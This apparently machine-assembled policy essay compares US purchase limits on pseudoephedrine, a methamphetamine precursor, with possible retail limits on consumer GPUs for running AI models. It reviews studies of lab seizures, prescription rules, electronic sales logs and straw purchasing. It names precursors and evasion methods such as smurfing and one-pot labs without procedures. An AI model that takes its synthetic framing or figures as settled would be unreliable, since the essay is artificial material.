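# What retail purchase limits on decongestants teach about controlling consumer-grade AI compute

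## Cold medicine, graphics cards and the argument that links them

Since 2006, United States federal law has limited how much pseudoephedrine one person may buy in a set period. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines, and it is also a starting material for the illegal stimulant methamphetamine. Shops must keep the medicine out of customers' reach, check who is buying and record the sale. The rule is meant to hamper a dangerous activity by rationing an ordinary product that it depends on. Consumer GPUs, the graphics cards sold to the public for games and creative work, are also ordinary products with a second use, since they can run artificial intelligence (AI) software. Whether purchase limits would do any good for GPUs depends partly on what they did for cold medicine and partly on how similar the two products are.

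### Pseudoephedrine and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine is a precursor of methamphetamine, a chemical that becomes part of the drug itself. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, calls it the primary essential ingredient of methamphetamine made in the United States. Ephedrine, a closely related medicine, can take its place.

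*Methamphetamine*, a background paper for Congress (Franco, 2007), dates the first illegal methamphetamine laboratories to the years after 1962, when new restrictions made two pharmaceutical brands of the drug harder to get. Motorcycle gangs ran those laboratories, at first around San Francisco, and used precursors other than ephedrine. Police pressure on the gangs in the 1980s pushed underground chemists towards ephedrine, an ingredient of cold remedies, which made production simpler and the drug stronger. Ephedrine then became the substance to control, but Congress could not simply get rid of it because, as Franco pointed out, it has legitimate medical uses.

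By the 2000s, American users were getting methamphetamine from two kinds of producer. Small toxic labs, as officials call them, make less than two ounces (56 grams) of the drug, and police have found them in homes, cars, hotel rooms and storage units. Super labs, which Mexican trafficking organizations ran in Mexico and California, can make more than ten pounds in 24 hours. Of the labs that American police seized from 2008 to 2011 and whose capacity they recorded, more than 87 percent were in the under-two-ounce class and fewer than 0.5 percent were super labs. But the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that Mexican organizations made about 80 percent of the illegal methamphetamine Americans were consuming when GAO reported in 2013.

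Federal law now limits each customer to 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month. A super lab produces about 500 times that weight of methamphetamine in a day, while a small lab produces at most about six times that weight in a batch. A few shoppers could plausibly supply a small lab, but a super lab would need a very large number of them.

The small labs drew attention out of proportion to their output because they harmed the people around them. They caught fire and exploded, and the DEA counted more than 21,000 children affected by labs between 2002 and 2011. Making a pound of the drug also leaves at least five pounds of toxic waste. A law that closed small labs would therefore do some good even if the national supply of methamphetamine barely changed, so the purchase limits' effects on labs and on supply need to be judged separately.

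### The federal purchase limit

Congress first targeted the wholesale trade, raising penalties for trafficking and regulating bulk imports, exports and distribution of the precursors. Measures like these are called upstream controls because they apply to manufacturers, importers, wholesalers or exporters rather than shop customers. By 2004 police were nonetheless reporting more than 24,000 lab incidents a year, a count that includes dump sites and finds of chemicals or glassware as well as working laboratories. That year Oklahoma became the first state to regulate retail sales, requiring an identity check and a log of all sales. By November 2005 more than 30 other states had passed retail laws.

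The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law on 9 March 2006, extended the approach to the whole country. The DEA explained its terms to shopkeepers in *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Questions & Answers*:

- A shop may sell one customer no more than 3.6 grams a day, however many separate transactions the customer makes.
- A customer may buy no more than 9 grams in 30 days.
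- The shop must keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet.
- The customer must show photo identification from a state or federal government, or an accepted substitute.
- The customer enters name, address, date and time in a logbook and signs it. The seller enters the product and the quantity, and checks the name against the identification.
- The shop must train its staff and certify to the DEA that it follows the rules.

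One small exemption lets a customer buy a single package of no more than 60 milligrams (two ordinary 30-milligram tablets) without showing identification or signing.

The limits are loose for somebody with a cold. The DEA calculated that the daily cap equals 146 tablets of 30 milligrams each. By the same conversion, the monthly cap is about 365 tablets, or twelve a day.

The daily cap limits what an ordinary shop may sell, while the monthly cap limits what a customer may buy. A paper logbook covers only one shop, so a shopkeeper cannot tell from it whether a customer has already reached 9 grams elsewhere. Some states have since required electronic logs that link many shops. Most of these are stop-sale systems, which block a sale that would take the buyer over the limit. The Act also lets states set stricter rules. Alaska, Iowa, Indiana, Minnesota and Wisconsin set lower monthly caps, while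 Oregon and Mississippi adopted prescription-only rules. Besides regulating shops, the Act limited imports of the precursors and told the State Department to work with Mexico against smuggling. Those measures make it harder to isolate the effect of the retail caps on lab incidents, which fell steeply until 2007 and then rose.

### What one graphics card can do

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Games use GPUs to draw images, and AI models use the same kind of calculation. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and using it means repeatedly multiplying inputs by those numbers. Developers use GPUs both to train models, which means finding good values for the weights, and to run them. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips for weeks or months, while running a finished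 model takes far less computing power.

A data-center GPU is a chip that manufacturers build for large computing facilities, with more memory and much faster links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, sells both sorts. Its best-known gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, while the H100 data-center chip has 80 and the newer B200 has 192, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) found in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that high-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and gave three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer cards in 2025 and about five times faster by 2035. Nvidia's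 license for its consumer driver software also forbids using the cards in data centers.

What a single card can run depends mostly on its memory. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so a model with 31 billion parameters takes up about 62 gigabytes, which fits on an H100 but not on an RTX 5090. Compressing the weights to four bits each, called quantization, shrinks the same model to about 16 gigabytes. It then fits on the gaming card with memory to spare, though it loses some accuracy. Google designed the two larger Gemma 4 models with this in mind. Its announcement, *Gemma 4*, lists a single H100 for the full versions and consumer GPUs for the compressed ones. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and run them without going through the developer. The Next Web (2026) reported that the 31-billion-parameter version ranked third among open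 models on a public leaderboard at its release in April 2026.

Newer models have followed the same pattern. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, from the commentary site Popular AI (2026), reports that the model runs in compressed form on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory and comfortably on one with 32. The site judged it capable enough for serious work as an agent, software that carries out a multi-step task on its own. The headline finding of Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* was that immature software held the model back however much memory the card had.

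The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best model able to run on one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, lags the best model anywhere by 6 to 12 months. Its data stop in August 2025, and it warned that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer. In 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, though most of those open models are too big for a gaming card's own memory. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* had already drawn the main lesson for policy, that models able to run on a personal computer are within reach of billions of people.

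Even the memory limit is somewhat flexible. In December 2026 a company filmed one older gaming card, the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090, running an open model with 748 billion parameters at its original precision. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) documents the run, which produced about 79 tokens (word fragments) a second, faster than most people read. The machine's three other GPUs sat idle. But most of the 510 gigabytes of weights sat in the machine's ordinary memory, about 468 gibibytes of it, alongside a server processor. The company was demonstrating its own product on hardware that few households own.

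Training a cutting-edge model takes far more than one card. Even before GPT-5, IAPS noted that developers typically used tens of thousands of data-center GPUs. The owner of a single card can still train an existing small model further on new examples.

### Why governments control AI hardware

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the computing hardware it needs. The case for it is that advanced AI takes a great deal of computing power, and the chips that provide it are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can refuse to hand over. Very few companies can make the best ones. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, so a government that wants to slow a rival's AI program, or to know who could build a dangerous system, may find hardware easier to control or track than anything else.

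So far, export controls have been the main instrument for controlling AI compute. The United States restricts foreign sales of advanced chips to hold back military and commercial advances by potential adversaries (Del Sozzo et al., 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security listed more specific fears in a November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disruption, the theft of algorithms and weaponized disinformation. Those fears concern foreign states and companies with access to a significant volume of computing power, rather than a shopper with one graphics card.

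Proposals for going further have mostly left gaming cards out as well. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* notes in passing that AI governance and verification schemes generally do not cover consumer hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into the chips themselves, explains why. It acknowledges that the leading gaming GPUs are not dramatically weaker for AI than the leading data-center ones. But too few of them probably exist for a rival to stockpile enough for a large system, and the effort would become more obvious as one buyer's share grew. Recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical. Malicious actors could still get relatively small amounts of computing power from gaming cards, and the study does not rule out that this could be dangerous, but it expects the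 drawbacks of restriction to outweigh the benefits.

No government appears to limit how many GPUs a person may buy in a domestic shop. The closest thing to a purchase log is one retailer's own policy. In October 2026, Morales's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* reported that the American electronics chain was asking RTX 5090 buyers for photo identification, where they would install the card and a signed promise to keep it in the country. The form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion but does not appear to be a federal requirement, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). The reports seem to rest on one customer's Reddit post, which TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* names as its source, and the Chinese technology site 快科技 wrote that the chain had not commented. Two other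 details from 快科技 matter for the comparison with cold medicine. The form asks who will use the card if that is not the buyer, and it does not record the card's serial number. The reports mention no cap on quantity, and the form is meant to prevent smuggling abroad, not misuse at home.

### The argument for limits at the shop

Published proposals mostly pass over consumer hardware, so the argument for retail GPU limits has to be pieced together. A law closely modeled on the decongestant rules would cap how many cards above a set performance level one person could buy in a given period. Shops would check identity and log each sale, and a stop-sale system would link the logs. The hope is that people who want to do harm with AI would find it harder to assemble the computing power, while gamers would hardly notice. This argument rests on six premises, all of which must hold, because even a cap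 that shops enforce perfectly achieves nothing if the buyer can get the same cards elsewhere or never needed more than one.

1. Per-buyer limits cut the misuse that shops supply. For cold medicine this means that the caps themselves left small labs short of pseudoephedrine and so reduced their number. A fall that would have happened anyway does not count.

2. Logs make the limits hold when purchases are split among many people. A straw purchaser is someone who buys within the limit on behalf of another person who collects the goods. The drug literature calls such a buyer a "smurf". No individual in the group breaks the cap, so the premise requires that somebody can spot the pattern in the records and act on it.

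3. The feared AI uses need more GPUs than one allowed purchase. A cap has to be at least one card, or it is a ban. If the harm in question is within reach of a single card, or of however many the law allows, then the limit does not touch it. The answer may differ for running a model that someone else has trained and for training a new one.

4. Restricted buyers lack other sources. The name for what happens when they have them is displacement: the activity moves to another source, place, method or product instead of stopping. A methamphetamine producer might turn to imports or a different precursor, and someone short of graphics cards might buy second-hand, use another kind of chip or rent computing power over the internet.

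5. The shop is a better place for control than the manufacturer or exporter. Thousands of shops sell cold medicine and graphics cards, and a handful of companies make the ingredients and the chips. The premise is that checks on customers catch something that upstream controls miss, or catch it at lower cost.

6. The gain outweighs the burden on lawful buyers. Every cap has a collateral burden, the costs it puts on people who were never its target. With cold medicine these include the queue at the counter, the signature, and a record of one's purchases in a database. Buyers of graphics cards include researchers, artists and small businesses as well as gamers, and some of them have good reasons to want several cards at once.

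## What purchase limits and prescription rules did to methamphetamine laboratories

The cold-medicine record directly tests premise 1, that per-buyer limits cut the misuse that shops supply. Most of the United States has relied on purchase limits, which cap how much any customer may buy. Oregon, Mississippi and 63 cities and counties in Missouri instead required a prescription, without capping how much a doctor may prescribe. They therefore tested a stricter rule than the GPU limits in question.

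### The national count

Police reported 24,155 methamphetamine lab incidents in 2004 and 6,951 in 2007, the first full year of the federal purchase caps. Federal, state and local officials told GAO that the retail restrictions were the main cause of this 71 percent fall. But the count more than doubled to 15,314 in 2010, with the caps still in force.

The officials blamed the rebound on straw purchasing and the new one-pot production method, which suits very small batches and needs less pseudoephedrine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) argue in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production...* that Mexico's restrictions on precursor imports in 2008 and 2009 also increased American production. If they are right, evading the caps became more rewarding just as straw purchasing and the one-pot method were spreading.

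The total also combines very different state histories. Tennessee's incidents fell from 2,369 in 2004 to 603 in 2007, then rose to 2,326 in 2011, while Washington state's fell from 962 to 240 to 33 in the same years. The same federal caps applied in both states. California's count had already halved between 2002 and 2004, from 1,764 to 855, before most of the retail laws existed. Factors other than the caps were raising lab numbers in some places and lowering them in others.

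### What the police count misses

Nobody can count working labs because their operators hide them, so every study of the retail laws relies on what police find and report. Those counts depend heavily on the definition used. The DEA's records for 2004 contain about 10,000 seizures of small labs but more than 24,000 incidents of all kinds.

Another weakness is that police departments report incidents voluntarily, except when the DEA pays for the cleanup. By February 2011 the DEA had spent its $8.3 million cleanup budget for the fiscal year, and the program did not restart until October, so police had less reason to report in the meantime. GAO considers the 2011 national count of 13,530 probably too low. Counts more than halved that year in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, while Missouri, which ran its own cleanup program, recorded a small rise. California also had its own program, but its count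 fell by about 40 percent, so the lapse in funding cannot explain everything. The database also changes, so two studies of the same state can start from different numbers if the researchers downloaded their data at different times. During 2012 the DEA's intelligence center in El Paso added more than 30,000 incidents from another system, some dating back to 1998.

The number of labs police discover is the number operating times the chance of finding each one, so discoveries fall in proportion to labs only if that chance stays constant. If a law halves the number of labs but makes each remaining lab 10 percent more likely to be found, discoveries fall by only 45 percent (0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55), and a researcher who counts only discoveries will underestimate the law's effect. This error is plausible, because some police departments began visiting people whose names appeared repeatedly in the shops'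 logbooks. Conversely, police may search less if they believe a new law has solved the problem, and then discoveries fall faster than labs do.

### Comparing states that acted at different times

A national trend cannot show whether lab numbers would have fallen without the laws. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, came closer to an answer by using differences in when states restricted retail sales. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states passed their own restrictions, and the rest came under the federal law in April 2006, so for much of that period only some states had restrictions.

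Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that adopted a restriction with the change over the same months in states that had not. The basic equation is

Y(s,t) = β × OTC(s,t) + α(s) + γ(t) + ε(s,t)

Here Y is the number of labs that police discovered in state s in month t. OTC (for "over the counter") is 0 before the state's restriction takes effect and 1 afterwards. The term α(s) captures lasting differences between states, such as Missouri always having more labs than Vermont. The term γ(t) captures anything that affects every state in the same month, such as a change in the national drug market, and ε(s,t) is random variation. The coefficient β is the average change that followed a state's own law, after accounting for these state and national differences. The researchers also gave each state its own trend line, so that β would not include a decline that was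 already under way.

The data covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia from January 2002 to March 2008. Before the restrictions, police in the average state found about 14 labs a month. The laws reduced that by about five, or 36 percent. In the twelve months before adoption, lab counts in the adopting states had not been diverging from those in other states, which supports attributing the fall to the laws.

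The 36 percent estimate depends on modeling choices. It rises to 48 percent without the state trend lines and to about 50 percent with curved trends. A version that uses the logarithm of the counts, which gives less weight to the states with the most labs, implies a fall of only about 20 to 30 percent. All of these versions show a fall, and the true short-term effect is probably between 20 and 50 percent.

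The declines by lab size fit the idea that shoppers were supplying small labs. Labs that could make less than two ounces per batch fell by 32 percent, and labs making two to eight ounces fell by 54 percent. Larger labs fell by an estimated 22 percent, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Weighting each size class by its typical batch, they estimated that the laws cut domestic production capacity by about a quarter. That estimate ranges from 17 to 28 percent, depending on assumptions about the batches and the largest labs.

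Walmart, Target and several other large chains planned to apply purchase limits in all their stores from about August 2005, whatever the local law required. Shops in states without a law may therefore have limited sales anyway, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. When Dobkin and colleagues restricted their analysis to the 22 states that had legislated before that date, they found that the number of labs fell by more than 40 percent.

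The bigger limitation is that the study ends in March 2008, when the national rebound had barely begun. It therefore shows that retail restrictions worked for a year or two, but not whether they kept working. Tennessee's return to its 2004 level suggests that in some states they did not.

### Which parts of the laws mattered

Like the federal law, most state laws combined a cap on quantity with other rules. For GPUs, it matters whether the cap itself reduced the number of laboratories, because a law could require identification without limiting how many cards a customer buys.

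McBride, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2008), in *The Relationship between State Methamphetamine Precursor Laws and Trends in Small Toxic...*, tried to separate the effects of the individual measures in state laws. They used nearly 40,000 seizures from 2004 to 2006 in 32 states, excluding states where police reported unreliably or found very few labs. Tennessee was among those excluded, which is unfortunate given its seizure numbers. They first compared seizures in each state before and after its law changed. Seizures fell after states limited quantities, after they required clerks to be involved in sales (by checking identification, for instance), and after they made illegal purchases a crime.

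They then compared states while controlling for all the rules at once. Quantity limits were still associated with fewer seizures. For pseudoephedrine, so were limits combined with checks by the clerk. Criminal penalties for buyers made no detectable difference. Naming an agency to enforce the rules was associated with fewer seizures for ephedrine but not for pseudoephedrine.

This is the most direct evidence that capping quantity had its own effect, but it is not very strong. States that adopted one rule usually adopted the others at about the same time. Dobkin and colleagues found correlations of 0.87 or higher between the main rules and did not try to separate their effects. McBride and colleagues accounted for nationwide changes only by calendar year, so a nationwide decline within a single year could be mistaken for the effect of a law that began partway through it. This problem is worse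 for the federal caps. Seizures fell after those caps began, even in seven states with none of the state rules the researchers examined, but the caps began everywhere in the same month, so there was no state without them for comparison.

### Price, drug use and crime

If closing labs had made methamphetamine scarce, its price should have risen and its purity fallen. Dobkin and colleagues looked at the prices undercover police paid, which averaged $49 a gram before the laws. Their estimates of the change afterwards range from a fall of $2.12 to a rise of $2.89, and none is distinguishable from zero. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all.

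The study measured methamphetamine use with workplace drug tests from the testing company Quest Diagnostics and hospital drug tests of patients aged 15 to 40. Across states, the correlation with methamphetamine use in national survey data was 0.89 for the workplace results and 0.85 for the hospital results. Before the laws, 0.37 percent of workplace tests were positive for amphetamines, and the laws had no detectable effect on that rate. The estimate is consistent with a fall of up to roughly 12 percent, but not with one as large as the fall in labs. Neither hospital test results nor arrests for possessing or selling the class of drugs that includes methamphetamine changed significantly.

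These tests detect whether someone has taken the drug in the past three to five days, and halving the dose shortens that window by only nine to twelve hours. They would therefore show when people quit but would mostly miss heavy users who cut down. The workplace data also end in April 2006, just as the last states came under the rules.

d'Este, in *Breaking the Crystal Meth Economy*, draws the opposite conclusion about use. This working paper compares crime in about 2,200 counties between 2001 and 2010, setting states that restricted sales in 2005 against states that did not. Crime fell by about 10 percent where the restrictions applied. Burglary and theft fell by 5 to 10 percent, and murders arising from brawls and violent arguments by about 8 percent. Killings connected to gangs and the drug trade did not change. The drop was larger in rural counties and in places where labs had been common,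 and it came mostly in the year of the law and the year after. d'Este's explanation is that heavy users took less of the drug, so they stole less to pay for it and were less often violent under its influence. The paper puts the fall in use at 30 to 35 percent.

The evidence on crime is better than the evidence on use. The 30 to 35 percent figure rests partly on a national drop of 35.7 percent in positive workplace tests between 2004 and 2006. But a national drop has no comparison group, and Dobkin and colleagues, using state-by-state results from the same testing company, found no link between positive tests and the timing of the laws. The figure also rests on a survey of young people in which the share who had ever tried the drug fell by 30 percent in one year, but people who quit because of a law would still count as having tried it. Admissions for treatment rose by 34 percent, which might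 mean that users could no longer get the drug or that more of them were in trouble.

Both studies could still be right if they measured different groups of people. Many small labs belonged to heavy users who cooked for themselves and a circle of friends, and who rarely took workplace drug tests. Hospital tests should have picked up more of these users, but their results did not change. Closing labs may also have reduced crime in nearby neighborhoods without much change in how many people used the drug.

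### Oregon and Mississippi

The prescription-only states tested a stricter rule. Their lab counts fell sharply, but so did the counts in most neighboring states, according to GAO.

| State | Prescription rule from | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | July 2006 | 632 | 232 | 43 | 17 | 11 |
| Washington | none | 962 | 547 | 240 | 70 | 33 |
| California | none | 855 | 510 | 307 | 301 | 122 |
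| Mississippi | July 2010 | 561 | 359 | 182 | 960 | 321 |
| Alabama | none | 803 | 529 | 249 | 673 | 293 |
| Arkansas | none | 1,361 | 701 | 380 | 671 | 308 |
| Louisiana | none | 178 | 144 | 54 | 163 | 70 |
| Tennessee | none | 2,369 | 1,751 | 603 | 1,494 | 2,326 |

Oregon's largest drop in lab incidents, from 632 to 232, came in 2005, when the state moved the medicine behind the counter but before the prescription rule began. The count fell to 67 in 2006, when the rule was in force for only half the year. GAO nevertheless estimated that the rule cut Oregon's rate of lab seizures per 100,000 people by more than 90 percent. It compared Oregon's rate with the rate in other states, before and after 2006, and adjusted for police numbers, drug arrests, distance from Mexico and other factors.

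That figure is hard to take at face value because the "before" period ran through 2006 and included the years when Oregon still had hundreds of labs. The state's 63 percent drop in 2005, far steeper than the national drop of 26 percent, therefore inflates the apparent effect of a rule that did not yet exist. GAO acknowledged that the rate had already been falling and was fairly low when the rule arrived. As a check, it also used synthetic control, a method that combines data from other states to build a comparison for the one under study. The combination matched Oregon's earlier history so poorly that GAO used it only to judge the direction of the effect, not its size.

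A 2012 study by James Cunningham and colleagues, which compared monthly seizures in Oregon with those in neighboring states, had found no significant fall after Oregon's prescription rule. One reason is that few labs were left by then. GAO attributed the disagreement to different statistical models and to incidents that the DEA had since added to its database. But between 2005 and 2011 lab incidents fell by 95 percent in Oregon and by 94 percent in Washington, which did not require a prescription, and this counts against GAO's reading. In GAO's favor, when it ran the same blending exercise on three neighboring states as if they had adopted the rule, it did not find reductions as large as Oregon's. The prescription rule may well have helped keep the last few dozen labs from coming back, but it cannot explain the disappearance of several hundred before it took effect.

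Mississippi is a better test, because its rule came four years after the federal caps, when labs were plentiful. The legislature passed the law in February 2010, and it took effect that July. Scott Cunningham and two other economists (not James Cunningham's team) used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without it. They weighted the other states so that the blend matched Mississippi's lab seizures just before the law, along with its unemployment, cigarette taxes and a few other features. The blend was roughly 29 percent Tennessee, 27 percent District of Columbia, 24 percent Missouri and 20 percent Kentucky.

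In the two years after the law took effect, police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, against 3,403 in the blend of other states used for comparison. That is 2,637 fewer labs, or 77 percent. An earlier draft, *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs...* (2014), counted from the month the law passed and found 2,291 fewer labs, or 65 percent. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the economists applied the same procedure to 48 other states and the District of Columbia, none of which had a prescription rule at the time. None showed as large a drop relative to how closely its own blend had matched it, so they estimated the chance of such a result at random to be about 1 in 50.

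The size of the estimated effect depends heavily on the blend. Lab counts in Tennessee, Missouri and Kentucky all rose in 2011. Counts in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, which border Mississippi but had no weight in the blend, fell by 54 to 57 percent between 2009 and 2011, compared with 67 percent in Mississippi. Part of the fall in those four states must reflect the missing cleanup money, which would not have affected Missouri in the same way. Arkansas also tightened its law in 2011, requiring a prescription from people without an Arkansas identity card or military identification. The money returned well before the two-year window closed, so its absence cannot explain the whole gap, but 77 percent is probably near the top of the plausible range.

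A smaller comparison within Missouri is consistent with the Mississippi study. Most of the Missouri communities that required prescriptions are in the southeast of the state, where lab incidents fell by nearly half between 2010 and 2011 while the statewide total rose by nearly 7 percent. The same cleanup program covered the whole state. Together, the Mississippi and Missouri results are fairly good evidence that a prescription rule reduces the number of small labs beyond what purchase limits achieve.

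The evidence does not show that requiring a prescription reduces the supply of methamphetamine. Cunningham and colleagues found no significant change in its price in Mississippi. Demand for the drug hardly responds to price, so even a modest shortage should raise the price, and the same kind of police data showed prices tripling after a federal crackdown on ephedrine distributors in 1995. Price data could still miss some effects. People who cook only for themselves don't buy the drug, so making it harder for them to cook would not affect its price, and a shortage in one state would hardly show if the drug is cheap to bring in from the next. The economists also had no usable data on drug use, because Mississippi's treatment records were incomplete for 2010 and the state did not contribute to the national hospital database. In Oregon, a regional anti-trafficking program's threat assessment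 described methamphetamine as highly available even after the labs had nearly vanished, because traffickers were bringing in the finished drug.

Both states have since repealed the rule, and from January 2022 pharmacies in Oregon and Mississippi could again sell pseudoephedrine without a prescription to customers who showed identification. If the rule had been suppressing labs, they should reappear after the repeal, but no evaluation of the repeals on the scale of the earlier studies appears to exist. Even a careful evaluation would be hard to interpret, because more than a decade of cheap imported methamphetamine may have left small producers with little reason to start again.

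### Fewer labs and the same amount of drug

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things.

| Study | Rule | Labs | Price | Use or crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobkin and colleagues | Retail restrictions, all states | Down 36% | No detectable change | No detectable change in drug tests or arrests |
| McBride and colleagues | Parts of the retail laws, 32 states | Down after quantity limits | Not measured | Not measured |
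| d'Este | Retail restrictions, 2,200 counties | Relies on the 36% estimate | Assumes a rise | Crime down about 10%; use inferred to be down 30–35% |
| GAO | Prescription-only, Oregon | Down over 90%, disputed | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Prescription-only, Mississippi | Down 77% | No detectable change | No data |

The retail laws could have a large effect on small labs and little effect elsewhere because those labs made a minority of the national supply. The DEA estimated that domestic labs below super-lab size made about 35 percent of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004. If the laws cut that output by about a quarter, the national supply fell by about 9 percent. If small labs made 20 percent of the supply, the more usual estimate, it fell by about 5 percent. Importers could easily replace a loss of that size. Workplace drug tests could also miss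 a drop that small, so the absence of any measured change in use does not prove that anybody replaced the lost supply. In *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, the journal version of their study, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) favor the view that production shifted across national borders.

Closing labs brought real but local benefits. Oregon's spending on lab cleanups fell from about $580,000 in 2005 to about $43,000 in 2011, and a state official told GAO that Oregon had not removed a child from a home with an active lab since 2007. In Mississippi, the number of children whom officials classed as endangered by drugs fell by 81 percent in the first year of the prescription rule. These gains are small compared with the total cost of methamphetamine to society. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for 2005 of $29 million for cleanup and environmental damage and $32 million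 for injuries and deaths from lab accidents, out of a total of about $23 billion. Those two items leave out some large costs, such as the roughly $70 million that Tennessee alone spent between 2007 and 2011 on foster care for children from lab homes. But even with such costs added, most of the harm comes from people using the drug, wherever it was made.

Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrow form. Retail restrictions that included a cap reduced the number of small producers for a while, and the cap itself probably contributed, but in much of the South and Midwest the gain then faded. The GPU version of the premise is harder to defend, because much of the benefit of the cold-medicine rules came from preventing fires, fumes and poisoned houses, none of which are caused by a graphics card running an AI model in somebody's bedroom. A limit on GPUs would have to be justified by a reduction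 in the harm people do with AI. The nearest equivalent for methamphetamine is use of the drug, which most of the evidence suggests the retail rules did not change.

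## Electronic purchase logs and straw purchasers

Linked electronic logs let a state total each person's purchases across many shops, which paper logbooks could not do. But under premise 2, the limits must also hold when a group splits its purchases, and accurate totals for each buyer are not enough to ensure that.

### How a sale passes through NPLEx

Most states with an electronic log use the National Precursor Log Exchange, or NPLEx. It runs on MethCheck, a program that Appriss developed and Kentucky adopted in 2008. By early 2016, 32 states required shops to track sales through NPLEx, according to *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse* (Freeman, Talbert and Troske, 2016). More than 38,000 retailers and about 6,600 law enforcement agents were using it.

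At the counter, the customer hands over a driver's license or other accepted identification. The clerk scans it and enters the product, and the system sends the buyer's details, the date and the number of grams to a central database, which holds every purchase made with that identification in all participating states. The sale goes ahead and the system records it unless it would take the total above 3.6 grams for the day, 9 grams for 30 days, or a stricter state limit. In that case, a message recommends refusing the sale. A clerk who feels threatened can override the message and complete the sale, and the system then alerts the police.

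The companies that make the medicine pay for NPLEx through their trade association, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA). States get it free if they pass a law requiring shops to log sales in real time and refuse illegal ones. GAO noted that the manufacturers might not always be willing to pay.

Manufacturers have an interest in logs because the main alternative is a prescription rule, which would shrink their market. In its 2010 testimony to Congress, CHPA argued that NPLEx blocks illegal sales across state lines as they happen, helps police identify methamphetamine producers and puts no new burden on honest customers. It added that lab counts had fallen by more than 90 percent from their peaks across the West, although only Oregon required a prescription. That last argument is sound, for the same reasons that Oregon is a poor test of prescription rules. The claim about honest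 customers is weaker, because CHPA promised faster sales but about three quarters of the Tennessee pharmacists who answered a 2012 survey said that NPLEx had made sales slower. Freeman and colleagues also note that CHPA paid for two of the studies that favor logs over prescriptions, and that it spent an average of about $1.4 million a year on lobbying between 2010 and 2015.

Some electronic logs, known as lead-generating systems, collect the same records as logs that refuse sales but leave police to search them later for people who bought too much. Tennessee ran one from 2005, and by 2008 pharmacies were voluntarily sending it about 85 percent of their sales. The state switched to NPLEx in January 2012, according to *Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (Mattson and Anderson 2013), an evaluation for the state Comptroller.

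Under a lead-generating log, a person who goes over the limit commits an offense and leaves a record that police can use to get a search warrant. Under a stop-sale system, the clerk refuses any sale over the limit. Police in Indiana and Tennessee, which both switched to stop-sale systems, told GAO that investigations had become slower and more laborious because people diverting the medicine no longer stood out in the records.

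### What a blocked sale means

In 2011, when 11 states were using NPLEx, shops made 15,479,147 sales through the system and it blocked 435,406 others, or about 2.7 percent of attempts. Blocked purchases made up about 3.5 percent of attempts by weight because they were larger on average than completed ones. Freeman and colleagues report that the system blocked between 3.4 and 4 percent of attempts in most years from 2012 to 2015, and 5 percent in 2015.

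Supporters of the logs often present blocked sales as prevented crimes. In August 2012, for instance, Harshman (2012) reported in *Tracking system stymies meth* that Washington state's new log had stopped more than 13,000 sales in nine months. But Washington police recorded only 12 lab incidents in all of 2012. Some of the blocked buyers may have been supplying producers elsewhere, since California officials believed that organized buyers in other western states were supplying super labs in California. Even so, 13,000 blocked sales in a state with so few recorded lab incidents suggest that many of the people turned away were not buying for any lab.

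A block shows only that a purchase would have broken a rule. That rule may not be the cap, since the system also blocks buyers who are too young and, in some states, people with methamphetamine convictions. An allergy sufferer who miscounts the days since the last box creates the same entry as a drug producer. Freeman and colleagues think the rise to 5 percent in 2015 probably came from a few states tightening their limits. If so, it doesn't show that buyers' behavior changed. A block also doesn't show that the medicine stayed on the shelf, because another customer may have bought it legally an hour later.

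The count is also unreliable. Mattson and Anderson found that some pharmacies' own software refused sales without reporting a block to NPLEx. They also found that one pharmacy system logged both the inquiry and the purchase or block that followed, so a single attempt appeared twice.

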